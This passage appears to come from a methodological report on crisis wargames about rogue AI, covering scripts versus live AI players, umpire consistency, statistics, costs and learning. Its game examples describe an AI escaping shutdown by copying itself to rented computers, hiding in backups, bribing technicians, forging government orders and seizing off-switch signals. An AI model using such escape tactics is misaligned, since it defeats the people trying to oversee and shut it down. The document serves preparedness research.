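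Runs of the same game can therefore differ because of the human players, the AI's strategy, the umpire's rulings and the dice. The staff often change the game between runs as well. Nobody seems to have measured all of these effects in a crisis game about AI. There is one good experiment on rulings, which used AI judges. In several crisis games on other subjects, the staff deliberately kept the opponent the same.

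### What each method holds fixed

The table assumes that the staff use the same briefings each time.

| Source of difference | Fixed script | Umpire improvising | Live AI player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| The AI's strategy | Same moves every time | Varies, even with the same umpire | Varies, especially with a new player |
| Umpire's rulings | Same, if the script includes the results | Vary | Vary, unless the rules are rigid |
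| Dice | Unnecessary, if the script includes the results | Vary | Vary |

The most repeatable method is a script that includes the results of the AI's actions, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency, because only the human players then vary between runs. With a live AI player, the staff can keep the AI's goals and abilities the same, but the player may use them differently each time. Using the same person in every run only partly solves this, because that person will have learned from the earlier runs.

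An AI with the same strategy in every run may still make different moves if the players act differently. If its strategy is to go quiet when anyone investigates, it will behave differently in a run where nobody does. A fixed script has it go quiet in the third turn of every run, even if the players never started an investigation. A branching script handles this better, although the umpire still has to judge whether the players have met the condition for a branch.

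The dice are the easiest source of variation to remove. The staff can roll them all before the first run and use the same list each time. Attaching each roll to an event, such as the AI's first attempt to copy itself, works better than attaching it to the order of play, because one extra move in the second turn would then give every later move a different roll.

### How much rulings vary

Epstein's experiment isolates the umpire's effect on outcomes by having AI judges rule twice on the same 378 actions from nine games. Each scripted player stated an action and its chance of success, and the judge turned these into a number to reach on a 20-sided die. The rolls and later actions stayed the same whatever the judges decided, so only a ruling could change an outcome.

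In one case a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the exercise's rules the player needed 9 and could add 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI judge not bound by those rules set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed on the same roll.

When the same AI judge repeated the adjudication, 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free. Replacing the judge with an AI from another company changed only about 3 percentage points more, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. If human umpires are similarly inconsistent, much of the apparent disagreement between two free umpires may be variation that a single umpire would show when judging the same game twice.

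Epstein also tried a panel of four AI judges. Its rulings changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes but raised the number of successes only from 271 to 279, so the panel must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. An organiser who compared only the success rates, 72 and 74 per cent, would miss most of this disagreement. It matters which actions succeed in a crisis game, but a success rate counts an AI's escape and a minister's press conference equally.

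Disagreement within the panel did little to predict which outcomes would change. Outcomes changed about 9 per cent of the time when the four judges largely agreed and about 10 per cent when they disagreed widely. An organiser shouldn't assume that a ruling is stable just because the judges agreed on it.

These percentages may be too high or too low for human umpires. The AI judges saw less of the game than a human umpire normally would, and knowing more might make rulings steadier. Human umpires also remember their earlier rulings and like to seem consistent. But they get tired, and they may find it harder to rule against a minister than against a student. Starting from an agreed number probably helps them too, and the lesson about success rates certainly applies to them, since it is only arithmetic.

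An organiser can test a human umpire in the same way, by copying 20 moves from an old run without their results and asking the umpire to rule on them again a few months later. If the umpire changed rulings as often as the AI judges did, about one outcome would change under semi-rigid adjudication and about three under free adjudication. Twenty moves are enough to reveal a very inconsistent umpire, but too few to tell a good one from an average one.

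In a real game, a changed ruling would also change what happens next. If the umpire decides that the AI failed to copy itself in the first round, the company may never begin the investigation that took up most of the previous run. The two runs would then have too little in common to compare turn by turn.

### Conclusions that depend on a few rulings

One published finding of the exercise was that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games. Only 15 of the 378 rulings were relevant to that finding.

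To estimate how fragile this makes the finding, suppose that each ruling has a 4.5 per cent chance of producing a different outcome the second time, which is about the middle of the semi-rigid range, and that the changes are independent. The chance that at least one of the 15 rulings changes is then 1 − 0.955¹⁵, or about 50 per cent. If each ruling has a 15 per cent chance of changing, a typical figure for free adjudication, the result is about 91 per cent.

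One changed ruling doesn't necessarily overturn the finding, though, since it may only change the count from six games out of nine to seven. When Epstein repeated the rulings in four set-ups, the count changed every time, but only by one or two games, and it never fell below six. The claim that the agents usually resumed the work still held.

Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, involved 190 rulings, at least one of which would almost certainly change in a repeat. But whether they adopted it depended on a running total that many actions contributed to, so a few changed rulings made little difference. The players adopted the condition in all nine games under every judge's first set of rulings, and in eight of nine under one of the repeats.

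Rulings probably don't change independently between runs when one person makes them all. An umpire who decides between runs that AI persuasion is overrated will probably change every ruling about persuasion. Compared with independent changes, grouped changes make it more likely that no rulings change, but also more likely that several change together and overturn the finding.

The most important conclusion of a crisis game may depend on even fewer rulings. The conclusion that the AI escaped, for example, can depend on a single ruling in the last round. If a free umpire's outcomes change 15 per cent of the time, roughly one such ending in seven would have been different if the same umpire had ruled again.

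### The price of a fixed script

A fixed script avoids most of this trouble, but it can produce the same misleading answer every time. In this invented example, a company has a plan for shutting down a rogue AI, and the AI is equally likely to use any of three strategies:

| The AI's strategy | How often the players shut it down |
|---|---|
| Hide in the company's backups | 80 per cent |
| Bribe a technician | 50 per cent |
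| Forge a government order | 20 per cent |

If an organiser scripts the AI to hide, the plan will work in about 80 per cent of runs, although the average across the three strategies is 50 per cent. Running the game another hundred times will make the organiser more confident in the 80 per cent figure but won't move it closer to 50.

A live AI player might do better than the script, but only by using the different strategies. A player who always hides will give the organiser the same 80 per cent as the script. If the AI could work out which strategy was best, it would forge the order every time, leaving the players with a 20 per cent chance. Each figure is correct for a particular assumption about how the AI behaves, but it would be a mistake to tell a company that its plan works 80 per cent of the time when the game tested it against only one kind of AI.

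The organiser could instead write three scripts and use each for ten runs. This would keep the AI consistent within each set and show that forgery is the plan's weak point, which an average of 50 per cent would hide. It wouldn't test the plan against a fourth strategy that the scriptwriter hadn't thought of.

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trade-off in games about cyberattacks. In the International Crisis War Game, the adversary follows a script. This makes data easier to collect, but nothing the players do in the first round can change the second. In Island Intercept, live teams play the United States and China, and an umpire uses dice to decide the results of their actions. The teams face the consequences of their decisions, but each run gives the researchers a different contest to analyse.

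They also point out that giving players more options generally increases the number of runs needed to find a statistically significant result. But if a script offers only a handful of options, players may lose interest and start deciding at random, which would bring back some of the variation the script was supposed to remove.

### What four runs and 43 runs can support

With any method, luck has a large effect on the results of a small number of runs. The usual measure of this effect is the standard error, which is roughly how far a result tends to fall from the true rate by chance. For an outcome with true probability *p* in *n* independent runs, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the outcome happens half the time, the standard error is 25 percentage points for four runs and about 8 for 43.

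RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times. If something had happened in two of those runs, its true rate could reasonably have been anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Even the same result in all four runs wouldn't be conclusive, since something that happens half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of happening in four runs out of four.

Smith and colleagues note whether a topic came up in all the runs, in two or in one, and sensibly leave the search for trends until they have enough runs. All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, but the staff had invited them to. Two groups chose to discuss how the public would react. Participants in one pointed out that the rogue agents had probably got into the telecommunications network, which the government would need for its response. This warning is useful even if no other group thinks of it, because an official can check it without knowing how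 often it comes up.

Since the script was nearly the same each time, the players probably account for most of the difference between the groups. But the staff made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action after earlier runs, to sharpen the discussion. Revising between runs is a good way to improve an exercise, but it makes the runs harder to compare. A later group might raise a new topic because of its members' experience or a new sentence in the briefing, and four runs are too few to tell which. Staff who want to compare runs can make their improvements after one or two trial runs and then keep the wording fixed.

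Intelligence Rising has a much larger sample, with 43 games. If an outcome occurred in about half of them, its true rate would probably lie between 35 and 65 per cent, enough to show that the outcome is neither rare nor nearly certain. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe results as happening "often" or in "most games", without counts. The game also varied between runs, because facilitators resolved similar actions in different ways and made small changes to the rules and the teams' assets.

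Only 17 of the 43 games have a completed documentation form. With 17 games, the standard error rises to about 12 percentage points. Those 17 may also not be typical, since facilitators are probably more likely to write up memorable games. The study lists the date, facilitator and client for all 43 games but not how each one ended, so nobody else can count the endings.

A standard error also reflects only chance variation between games. If all the facilitators share a mistaken belief about how easily governments cooperate, the mistake will affect all 43 games and the standard error won't reflect it.

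Comparing two versions of a game takes more runs than describing one. With 20 runs using a live AI player and 20 using a script, the standard error of the difference in how often an outcome occurs is about 16 percentage points when the outcome is close to even. The gap would have to be around 30 points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. One game of each kind can't show whether the choice of AI changed the result. For example, the two AI Futures games with opposite endings differed in several ways, so nobody can tell which difference decided the result.

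### Randomised crisis games

Researchers can avoid that last problem by changing one detail of a game and deciding at random which players get which version. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, did this in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to its paper *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS wanted to know whether players would handle a crisis differently if they didn't know how far a nuclear-armed rival had built AI into its armed forces and government.

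The players represented a fictional country, Green State, whose ally was in a dispute with a rival, Purple State. The staff randomly split them between two rooms and gave both groups the same information, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. Only one group knew how that AI compared with Green's.

The staff kept the opponent the same by deciding all of Purple's moves beforehand. Purple carried out limited strikes on Green's ally in the second round and much wider strikes on both countries in the third, whatever the players did. The players didn't know the moves were fixed. CSIS calls the design 1.5-sided, though in the US Army War College's terms it is one-sided. The players chose their responses from a menu of 24, which made the responses easy to count.

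On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The exception was the third round, when players who didn't know about Purple's AI preferred a more aggressive, though still non-nuclear, military response. This may be a real effect, but the study reports about six comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time.

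The lack of a difference elsewhere is also weak evidence, because 29 players are too few to show any but a large effect. Players in the same room heard one another's arguments, so one persuasive person could have swayed half the sample. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a larger game of this kind, the International Crisis War Game, with 580 players to study how uncertainty about cyber weapons affects nuclear crises. In *International Crisis Stability War Game*, Schneider describes it as a one-sided game with two separate moves and no adjudication, played by 115 teams. Because the adversary was scripted and there was no umpire, runs differed only in their players and the version they received. Even so, dividing 115 teams among four versions leaves about 29 for each, and the standard error for an outcome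 that half the teams reach is about 9 percentage points.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports another example, a crisis between the United States and China with a scripted opening. Each team had a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers randomly assigned it high or low accuracy and a crew with much or little training.

In these games, the opponent is always a state, and AI, if it appears at all, is a weapon or a tool of government. The method should still work when the opponent is a misaligned AI. Smith and colleagues are considering giving future players of Robot Insurgency a way to trace the attack quickly. RAND can learn whether this changes players' advice by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the groups. If all the later groups receive it, any difference from the earlier groups' advice may be due to who
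took part.

Because Purple was going to escalate whatever its players did, CSIS could learn only what they chose. To find out whether tracing an attack quickly helps people contain an AI, researchers need an AI that can respond to being traced. They can use a live AI player and still assign groups at random, though the AI's varying behaviour will make small effects harder to detect. It would help if the AI player didn't know which version the group had received.

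### What to record in a live game

Nobody can repeat a live game exactly, but with good records other people can work out why two runs differed. Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge should publish a short statement of how it makes its rulings, how often it gives different rulings on the same question, and how many rulings support each conclusion. Most of this statement would work equally well for human umpires.

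The staff can write down a good deal before play:

- the AI player's briefing, word for word, and how they chose the goals
- the schedule of the AI's abilities and the method of adjudication
- every change since the previous run
- the players' professional backgrounds, and how often each of them, including the AI player, has played before
- what will count as success, such as "no copy of the AI is running at the end of round four"

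The last item prevents arguments later. If the AI survives only on one disconnected laptop when the game ends, some participants will call that a human victory and others a delay.

During play, each of the AI's secret moves needs a few lines. For the copy on rented computers, an entry might read:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the AI player knew | The company has started checking its bills |
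| The move and its purpose | Move to a second rental firm, to keep running without supervision |
| An alternative the player rejected | Stop all activity for a month |
| The umpire's odds and reason, written before the roll | 60 per cent, because the new firm rarely checks its customers |
| Roll and result | 71 on a hundred-sided die, so the move failed |
| What other teams could notice | A rejected application in the company's name |

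The rejected alternative shows whether the AI player considered going quiet. The odds and the roll let another umpire reconsider the result. An umpire who would have given the move an 80 per cent chance can see that it would have succeeded on the same roll.

The staff should also record anything they stop the AI player from doing and any help they give it. Otherwise, a reader comparing two runs may think one AI player was timid when the umpire had asked for no attacks before the minister arrived.

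Someone needs time to write all this down. The form for Intelligence Rising covers changes to the format, the story at each stage and a ranking of eleven themes, which is a lot to ask of a facilitator who has just spent hours running the game. RAND uses a dedicated notetaker. In a game with a live AI player, the notetaker needs to see the notes that pass between that player and the umpire, because the most important moves may never be mentioned in the room.

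After the game, the staff can count the rulings behind each main conclusion and ask a second umpire to judge those rulings again without seeing the rolls or results. If the AI's escape depended on one ruling with a 60 per cent chance of success, the staff should report that figure in the same sentence as the escape.

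## Staff, time and preparation

Representing the AI takes staff time, as does keeping good records. Most of the work for a script comes before play, while a live AI player requires more work on the day. An umpire who improvises needs less preparation than a scriptwriter and no extra player, but has to run the game and play the AI at the same time. Nobody seems to have compared how long these methods take in a game about AI, so the comparison has to rest on session lengths from a few AI games, experience from cybersecurity exercises and military wargames, and some arithmetic.

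### Who does what, and when

| Stage | Script | Live AI player | Umpire improvising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before play | Writers and AI experts draft the briefings, and testers look for gaps | The organiser recruits an AI player and a reserve. The staff write the AI's goals and abilities and set up a private channel | The umpire writes down the AI's goals, abilities, resources and knowledge |
| During play | The facilitator keeps time. If the script branches, an umpire checks the triggers | The AI player chooses moves. The umpire rules on them and replies in private | The umpire chooses the AI's moves and rules on everybody's |
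| After play | The staff bring the script up to date | The AI player explains the AI's plans, and the staff compare them with the notes | The umpire explains the AI's plans, and a colleague reviews the rulings |

The hardest part of preparing for a live AI player may be finding one. The National Security Institute says that using human experts as adversaries is resource-intensive, difficult to scale and dependent on who is available. The institute was testing an AI replacement for these experts, so it had some reason to emphasise the drawbacks, but an AI player does need to know about AI, think quickly and be free all day. If the facilitator of a scripted game falls ill on the morning of the game, almost anyone who can run a meeting can read out the briefings, but a reserve AI player must already have studied the AI's goals.

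Good umpires are hard to find too. Armed forces often depend on scarce wargaming expertise, according to *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026). An organiser outside the armed forces probably has fewer people to ask.

The best evidence about how much work it takes to write a script comes from cybersecurity teaching. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 exercises with 743 trainees, most of them undergraduates. Software delivered each inject at a set time or when a team met a condition, such as blocking a particular internet address. Designers tended to underestimate how long a first exercise would take to write. Running it again took little extra effort, mainly adjusting some details and assigning the new participants.

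Branching scripts were difficult partly because designers naturally think about what happens next in the story, but a script also has to cover what happens if the expected event doesn't occur. Some exercises looked fine on paper but froze because the trainees missed an action the designer had thought obvious, so the condition for the next inject was never met. An AI game would freeze too if the next piece of news depended on the company questioning its model and nobody thought to do it. A test player who deliberately avoids the obvious actions should find most of these gaps in an afternoon.

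A scripted exercise can need few staff once the script works. Thirteen of the 25 exercises ran without an instructor, and 11 of those practised the response to a lost mobile device. But software can mark a multiple-choice answer about a lost phone much more easily than it can judge a minister's argument for closing a data centre. Where instructors had to judge answers, teams sometimes had to wait because several reached the same point at once. Vykopal and colleagues recommend giving instructors prewritten replies to likely messages. An umpire could similarly prepare the AI's answers to predictable questions, such as whether it has copied itself.

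This bottleneck is worst for an umpire who improvises the AI's moves. An umpire who has ten minutes to judge 24 moves, and spends three of them choosing the AI's move, has less than 18 seconds for each ruling. According to the German armed forces' wargaming handbook, which Epstein cites, rulings should be quick, consistent and clearly communicated to the players. An umpire working at this speed will probably drop the explanations of rulings first.

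### How long the games last

None of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency had to prepare, so its four two-hour runs took about 100 hours of players' time in total. One six-hour game with twelve players takes 72 hours. According to *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI. It would be hard to run that many if every official had to read a long briefing and give up a whole day.

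AI Futures games are much longer than *The Endgame*. One player who had tried both said the AI Futures game took more than six hours and *The Endgame* an hour and a half, and thought they had perhaps learned about as much from each. This is one person's tentative impression of two different games, so it doesn't show that the extra hours are wasted. People play the AI in both formats, so a live AI player doesn't require a long session. The number of turns and the time allowed for discussion probably affect the length more. If private notes and rulings add five minutes to each turn, a four-turn game becomes only 20 minutes longer.

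Extra rounds don't fix hurried rulings, which the same player noticed in both games, because each round adds more moves to judge. An organiser who can add a second umpire or lengthen the session, but not both, should probably add the umpire.

A military game can take far longer. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, War Room, 2025) describes Pacific Strategy, a three-day game at the US Army War College in which student teams fight over Taiwan. After each turn, one instructor immediately tells the students the main results while the others write a detailed report, which follows 30 to 60 minutes later. Two umpires in a crisis game could divide the work the same way, so the teams could start discussing the news while the second umpire finishes the details.

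### When a script becomes cheaper

Suppose a scripted game takes 120 staff hours to prepare and 8 per run, with a facilitator and a notetaker working four hours each. The same game with a live AI player takes 40 hours to prepare and 20 per run, because a facilitator, an umpire, a notetaker and the AI player each work five hours. These figures are invented, but the general pattern, that a script takes a long time to write and little time to run again, fits what Vykopal and colleagues found.

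For *n* runs, the script takes 120 + 8*n* hours in total and the live version takes 40 + 20*n*. The script needs 80 more hours of preparation but saves 12 hours per run, so it takes less time overall from the seventh run onward (80 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.7).

| Runs | Script, total hours | Live AI player, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 60 |
| 4 | 152 | 120 |
| 6 | 168 | 160 |
| 7 | 176 | 180 |
| 12 | 216 | 280 |

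The script therefore takes fewer hours in total if there are seven or more runs. On these figures, an organiser planning four runs, as RAND did, would save 32 hours by using a live AI player, but would lose the consistency that RAND wanted.

The break-even point depends heavily on how long the script takes to prepare, which is the estimate organisers are most likely to get wrong. If the script takes 180 hours instead of 120, using it takes less total staff time only from the twelfth run.

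Updating can matter even more, because a change to what the AI can do may affect every later briefing in a script. The live version needs updating too, but the staff may have to change only the AI player's instructions and the schedule of abilities. Suppose the script needs 36 more hours of revision than the live version every three months:

- If the organiser completes all the runs within three months, there is nothing to revise, and the script is still cheaper from the seventh run.
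- With two runs a month, each revision serves six runs, and the script is cheaper from the tenth.
- With one run a month, each revision serves three runs. That costs 12 hours per run, which is exactly what the script was saving, so it never catches up.

An organiser using a script should therefore hold the runs close together. It also helps to keep the facts most likely to change, such as how long the AI can work unsupervised, on a single page that the briefings refer to. A revision might then take six hours instead of 36.

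An improvised AI can save staff time because one person both runs the game and chooses the AI's moves. If it takes 30 hours to prepare and 15 hours per run, it takes less time than a scripted AI for the first twelve runs, and less than a live AI player for any number of runs. Most of that saving disappears if the organiser adds a colleague to choose the AI's moves.

Players' time also matters. If the live version keeps twelve players for one extra hour, it uses another 12 hours of their time per run, which equals the staff time the script saves. An hour with a senior official is usually much harder to arrange than an hour with a notetaker. Scriptwriters can work whenever they like, while an umpire and an AI player must be free at the same time as everyone else.

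### Language models as umpires' assistants

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can take over some of the umpire's work. In Pacific Strategy, the instructors gave a language model the scenario, their course material, each team's private instructions and the teams' plans for the turn. It identified where the plans clashed, recommended an outcome and drafted a timeline of events and the next intelligence report. In large battles, the instructors decided the result and the model estimated the losses. For one failed landing, it estimated losses of about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades.

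The instructors still had to check everything because the model sometimes invented facts. They also occasionally changed an outcome so that students had to deal with a particular problem, such as a disabled ship. Spahr and colleagues considered the experiment a success and found the process became more efficient each turn, though they give no figures for the time saved. Small Wars Journal reports a larger effect in US Air Force exercises, where AI cut adjudication from hours to minutes.

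In an AI crisis game, the umpire might rule that the copied model survived but left a billing record. A language model could then draft the invoice, a puzzled email from the accountant and the next briefing for each team. This would save a lot of typing, but a language model that has been given the AI player's secret notes may reveal them. If the accountant's email mentions "the copy", for example, the company learns that the copy exists. It is safer to give the language model only the facts that the receiving team is allowed to know.

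Clear rules seem to make AI umpiring assistants more reliable. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a trial in which AI helped adjudicate a wargame. At first the AI explained the rules well but applied them inaccurately, and it followed them much better after staff put them into a structured format. Epstein's AI judges were also more consistent when they started from a number in the rulebook. Crisis games about AI usually have few rules, so their umpires may get less help with rulings than NATO's did.

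Developers and umpires may disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe software that can write injects in response to players' decisions and evaluate outcomes. They regard a language model's tendency to make things up as an advantage in wargames, because an open-ended game needs outcomes that nobody planned. That is reasonable when the umpire wants ideas for the accountant's email, but if the model invents a second data centre, the players could waste half an hour trying to find it.

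Letting a language model make the ruling is riskier. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, warns that a model with wide discretion over rulings can introduce bias, inconsistency or inappropriate escalation. Asking the model to explain a ruling doesn't fully solve the problem, because its stated reasons may not be what produced the ruling.

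Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), three members of the U.S. Naval War College's wargaming staff, argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that people can challenge and change a human umpire's ruling but often accept a computer's without question. The contrast is probably less sharp than they suggest, because human umpires can also decide by instinct and invent a reason afterward. Still, a player can argue with a human umpire in the debrief, and the umpire may well admit that the ruling was a guess. Umpires can reduce the risk of deferring to the model by writing down their own ruling before looking at its recommendation.

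Matlin and colleagues think the risks grow when AI systems act as both player and umpire. This can happen by accident. In Pacific Strategy, AI helped to judge the students' plans, but the students had also used a language model to help write them. Epstein cites research in which AI judges favoured their own writing. If the live AI player drafts moves with the same model that advises the umpire, those moves may get an unfair advantage over a plan that an official wrote without AI. The umpire can ask who has used which model, and leave a model out of rulings on moves it helped to write.

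Umpires can do some of their work before the game, with or without a language model. The instructors in Pacific Strategy kept having to answer questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. At the Naval War College, experts agree on the odds of common engagements in advance, and umpires look them up during play. An AI game could have a similar reference sheet. For example, a two-terabyte model takes nearly four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, so a company that cuts the connection after three hours prevents a complete copy. The umpire would still have to judge whether the AI persuades the minister, but would have more time to think about it.

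Compton and colleagues suggest using AI after play to search notes, surveys and orders for patterns, a task analysts now do slowly by hand. A staff member should check a sample of the AI's findings against the original notes, especially any claim about what the players intended.

Confidentiality may rule out some of this help. The War College's instructors began with a government-provided system, but it kept freezing and losing information, so they moved to commercial ones, often paying for the subscriptions themselves. Spahr and colleagues worried that even unclassified games could reveal how American officers think. In a crisis game about AI, the staff might be giving a company's chatbot the officials' plans for shutting down that company's model. The organiser should get the participants' agreement first, or use a model that runs on the organiser's own computers.

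## What the players learn

A game is worth the staff time only if somebody learns from it, and what people learn depends on their role. The person playing the AI spends the game looking for weaknesses in the human institutions. The other players find out how their decisions hold up against whatever the AI does. In a scripted game, only the scriptwriter practices seeing the crisis from the AI's side.

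Nobody seems to have measured what players learn from either kind of AI crisis game. The published evidence from AI games consists of participants' accounts and staff-compiled lists. Measurements of learning have to come from other fields, mainly chess and negotiation.

### Learning from the AI's side

Adler found that the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. An official planning a shutdown tends to ask whether the plan covers everything, while a player trying to survive it asks who will hesitate, who hasn't heard about the order and which office closes at five. After an afternoon playing the AI, an official may notice that the night shift at a data centre doesn't know whose orders to follow.

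The AI player may also discover that the AI's most dangerous opponent is another AI. In the AI Futures game with five large factions, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. Human teams can easily overlook this because all the AIs may look like one enemy. If an AI player tells the officials afterwards that they spent two rounds worrying about a rival company's model, the officials may realise they could have used one AI against the other.

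In the roleplaying game *The Treacherous Turn*, all the players jointly act as a misaligned AI. In the starter scenario, an AI built to play games is placed in an unfamiliar one, where it scores points for expressions of human happiness. Players will probably soon realize that it is easier to produce smiles than to make anybody happy. By playing the AI, they learn how it can follow its goal faithfully and still do something its designers would hate. The game's designers put fun first because they thought the game would be useless without it.

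When the roles are reversed, the game master plays all the humans, so the players learn how the game master thinks a government would react, which may be quite wrong. Officials who need to practise their own jobs also can't do so. An ordinary crisis game can give them some of the benefit of the reversal if each human team spends ten minutes of the debrief planning, as the AI, how to get round another team's precautions.

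### What RAND's players found missing

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which used a fixed script, produced a list of things officials would want in such a crisis but don't have. Notetakers recorded what players asked for and the needs that the discussion only implied. Analysts then compared the notes from the four runs.

Players most wanted a fast way to find out who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the culprit and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. According to Smith and colleagues, players would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

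Players therefore also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively. It would need to know which machines were in use, which were most dangerous and which companies could switch them off. Some of those companies would be abroad. The players had no list of infrastructure to unplug first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an AI that controlled the software could presumably ignore a software switch.

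The players also wanted plans, written before the crisis, for tracking and shutting down compromised systems, contacting other governments and talking to the public. Two groups disagreed about what the public should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the government needed.

The script strongly influenced this list because it kept the attacker's identity secret at first. In a crisis where the company calls the White House to admit that its model has escaped, attribution might hardly come up. RAND plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios, which should help separate general gaps from those that one scenario created.

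### Lists of gaps and tests of plans

An AI that adapts isn't much help in discovering gaps such as a government's lack of a list of vulnerable networks, because the list is missing whatever the AI does. Putting the same problem to many different groups is more useful. If one group in five would think of a particular gap, the chance that at least one of *n* groups mentions it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for four groups and 89 per cent for ten.

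A script makes it practical to run a game with many groups. *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants, all about an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-turn exercise for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional government-backed AI model. If the German officials ask for something that the French already have, the two governments can compare arrangements.

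With a live AI player, one group might spend the afternoon on a banking failure and another on a forged election result. Together, the groups might well think of a wider range of gaps. But if only the first group asks for backup communications, the staff can't tell whether the second group overlooked them or didn't need them.

A list of gaps can't show whether filling one would help. Suppose the government gets its physical off switches, all operated by one emergency radio signal. A live AI player might get hold of the signal and use it first, stopping ambulances and food deliveries so that the public turns against any further shutdown. The officials would learn that they had given the AI a weapon and would have to decide next turn whether to disable the switches.

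Smith and colleagues are considering giving future groups finished plans to criticise. A critical discussion will find some of the faults without an AI player, but participants are often polite about a colleague's plan and can stop after two or three sensible objections. A live AI player has to keep looking until it finds a fault it can exploit. A common script is therefore the better starting point for organisers who want to know what officials lack, while a live AI player is better for testing whether a plan survives.

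### Measured learning

The largest study of people learning against an artificial opponent comes from chess. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, analysed 1.6 million tournament games by more than 50,000 players between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe from 1977 but reached Soviet players only after 1989, so the researchers could compare how much players improved after gaining access with how much others improved over the same period without it.

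Western European players improved from 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up from 1989. Two other results make it more likely that chess computers were responsible. Early models gave better practice to a person playing white, and players' results improved more with white than with black. Only players weaker than the computers of the time benefited. Players with few chess events nearby gained more, presumably because they had fewer people to practise with.

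Players with access to chess computers also became less successful at exploiting human opponents' blunders. Computers don't make careless mistakes from tiredness as people do, so training with them gave players less practice at exploiting such mistakes.

A chess computer responds to every move, so it is more like a live AI player than a fixed script. The study can't show whether a script would have taught people less, but it suggests that the opponent has to be good enough for people to learn from. A former head of cybersecurity may learn very little from an AI player who has no experience in the field.

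The result about blunders raises a problem for crisis games, because officials train against a person to prepare for a machine, the reverse of chess players who trained against machines and then faced people. The person playing the AI might forget about a copy of the model or lose concentration, and a team that wins because of this has practised exploiting human mistakes. Real AI systems also make mistakes, but often different ones, so the umpire can reasonably remind an AI player about a forgotten copy that the AI itself would have remembered.

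In *Training with Automated Agents Improves People's Behavior in Negotiation and Coordination Tasks*, Lin, Gal and colleagues ran experiments with hundreds of people. Some practised with other people, some practised with computer agents, and others designed an agent to act for them. In a talk on the three-player coordination task, Mazliah and Gal reported that people who had practised with computer agents performed better when they then played with a leading computer agent. Because they were tested with a computer agent, the result may not carry over to working with people.

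Officials in a crisis need both kinds of skill, because they have to outwit an AI and persuade one another. If they spend the whole game watching the AI, they may not get much better at negotiating with the AI company. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these tasks involved ministers, secret moves or an emergency.

UK Fight Club, a wargaming group, compared human and scripted opponents less formally. Two members fought a computer battle in which one attacked a village on Salisbury Plain and the other defended it. The group had used the game's scripted opponent in four of its five earlier training missions. It considered a scripted opponent useful when time was short and players were learning basic tactics. Against a human, the players paid less attention to what their weapons could do and more to outwitting their opponent.

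Before the fighting began, each side bought extra equipment with a limited number of points and tried to guess what the other would buy. An AI company that has to divide its staff between guarding its network and testing its model faces a similar problem. A live AI player makes that choice harder because they may be guessing what the company will neglect.

The account covers one battle between two enthusiasts, who didn't play the same battle against the script. It is useful mainly for describing what each player misunderstood, which came out only when they talked afterwards.

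### Enjoyment and players' own reports

Players will probably give a game with a live AI player good ratings on the questionnaire that most organisers hand out at the end, but those ratings may have little to do with learning. *A multisession evaluation of an adaptive competitive arm rehabilitation game* cites research in which people enjoyed competing more when they believed their opponent was human, whether or not it was. Officials who know that a colleague is playing the AI might therefore rate a game more highly even if the colleague makes the same moves a script would.

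Enjoyment still matters, because bored players stop trying and busy officials won't come back. But players can answer yes to "Did you find the exercise valuable?" just because they enjoyed it, so their answers don't show whether it was useful.

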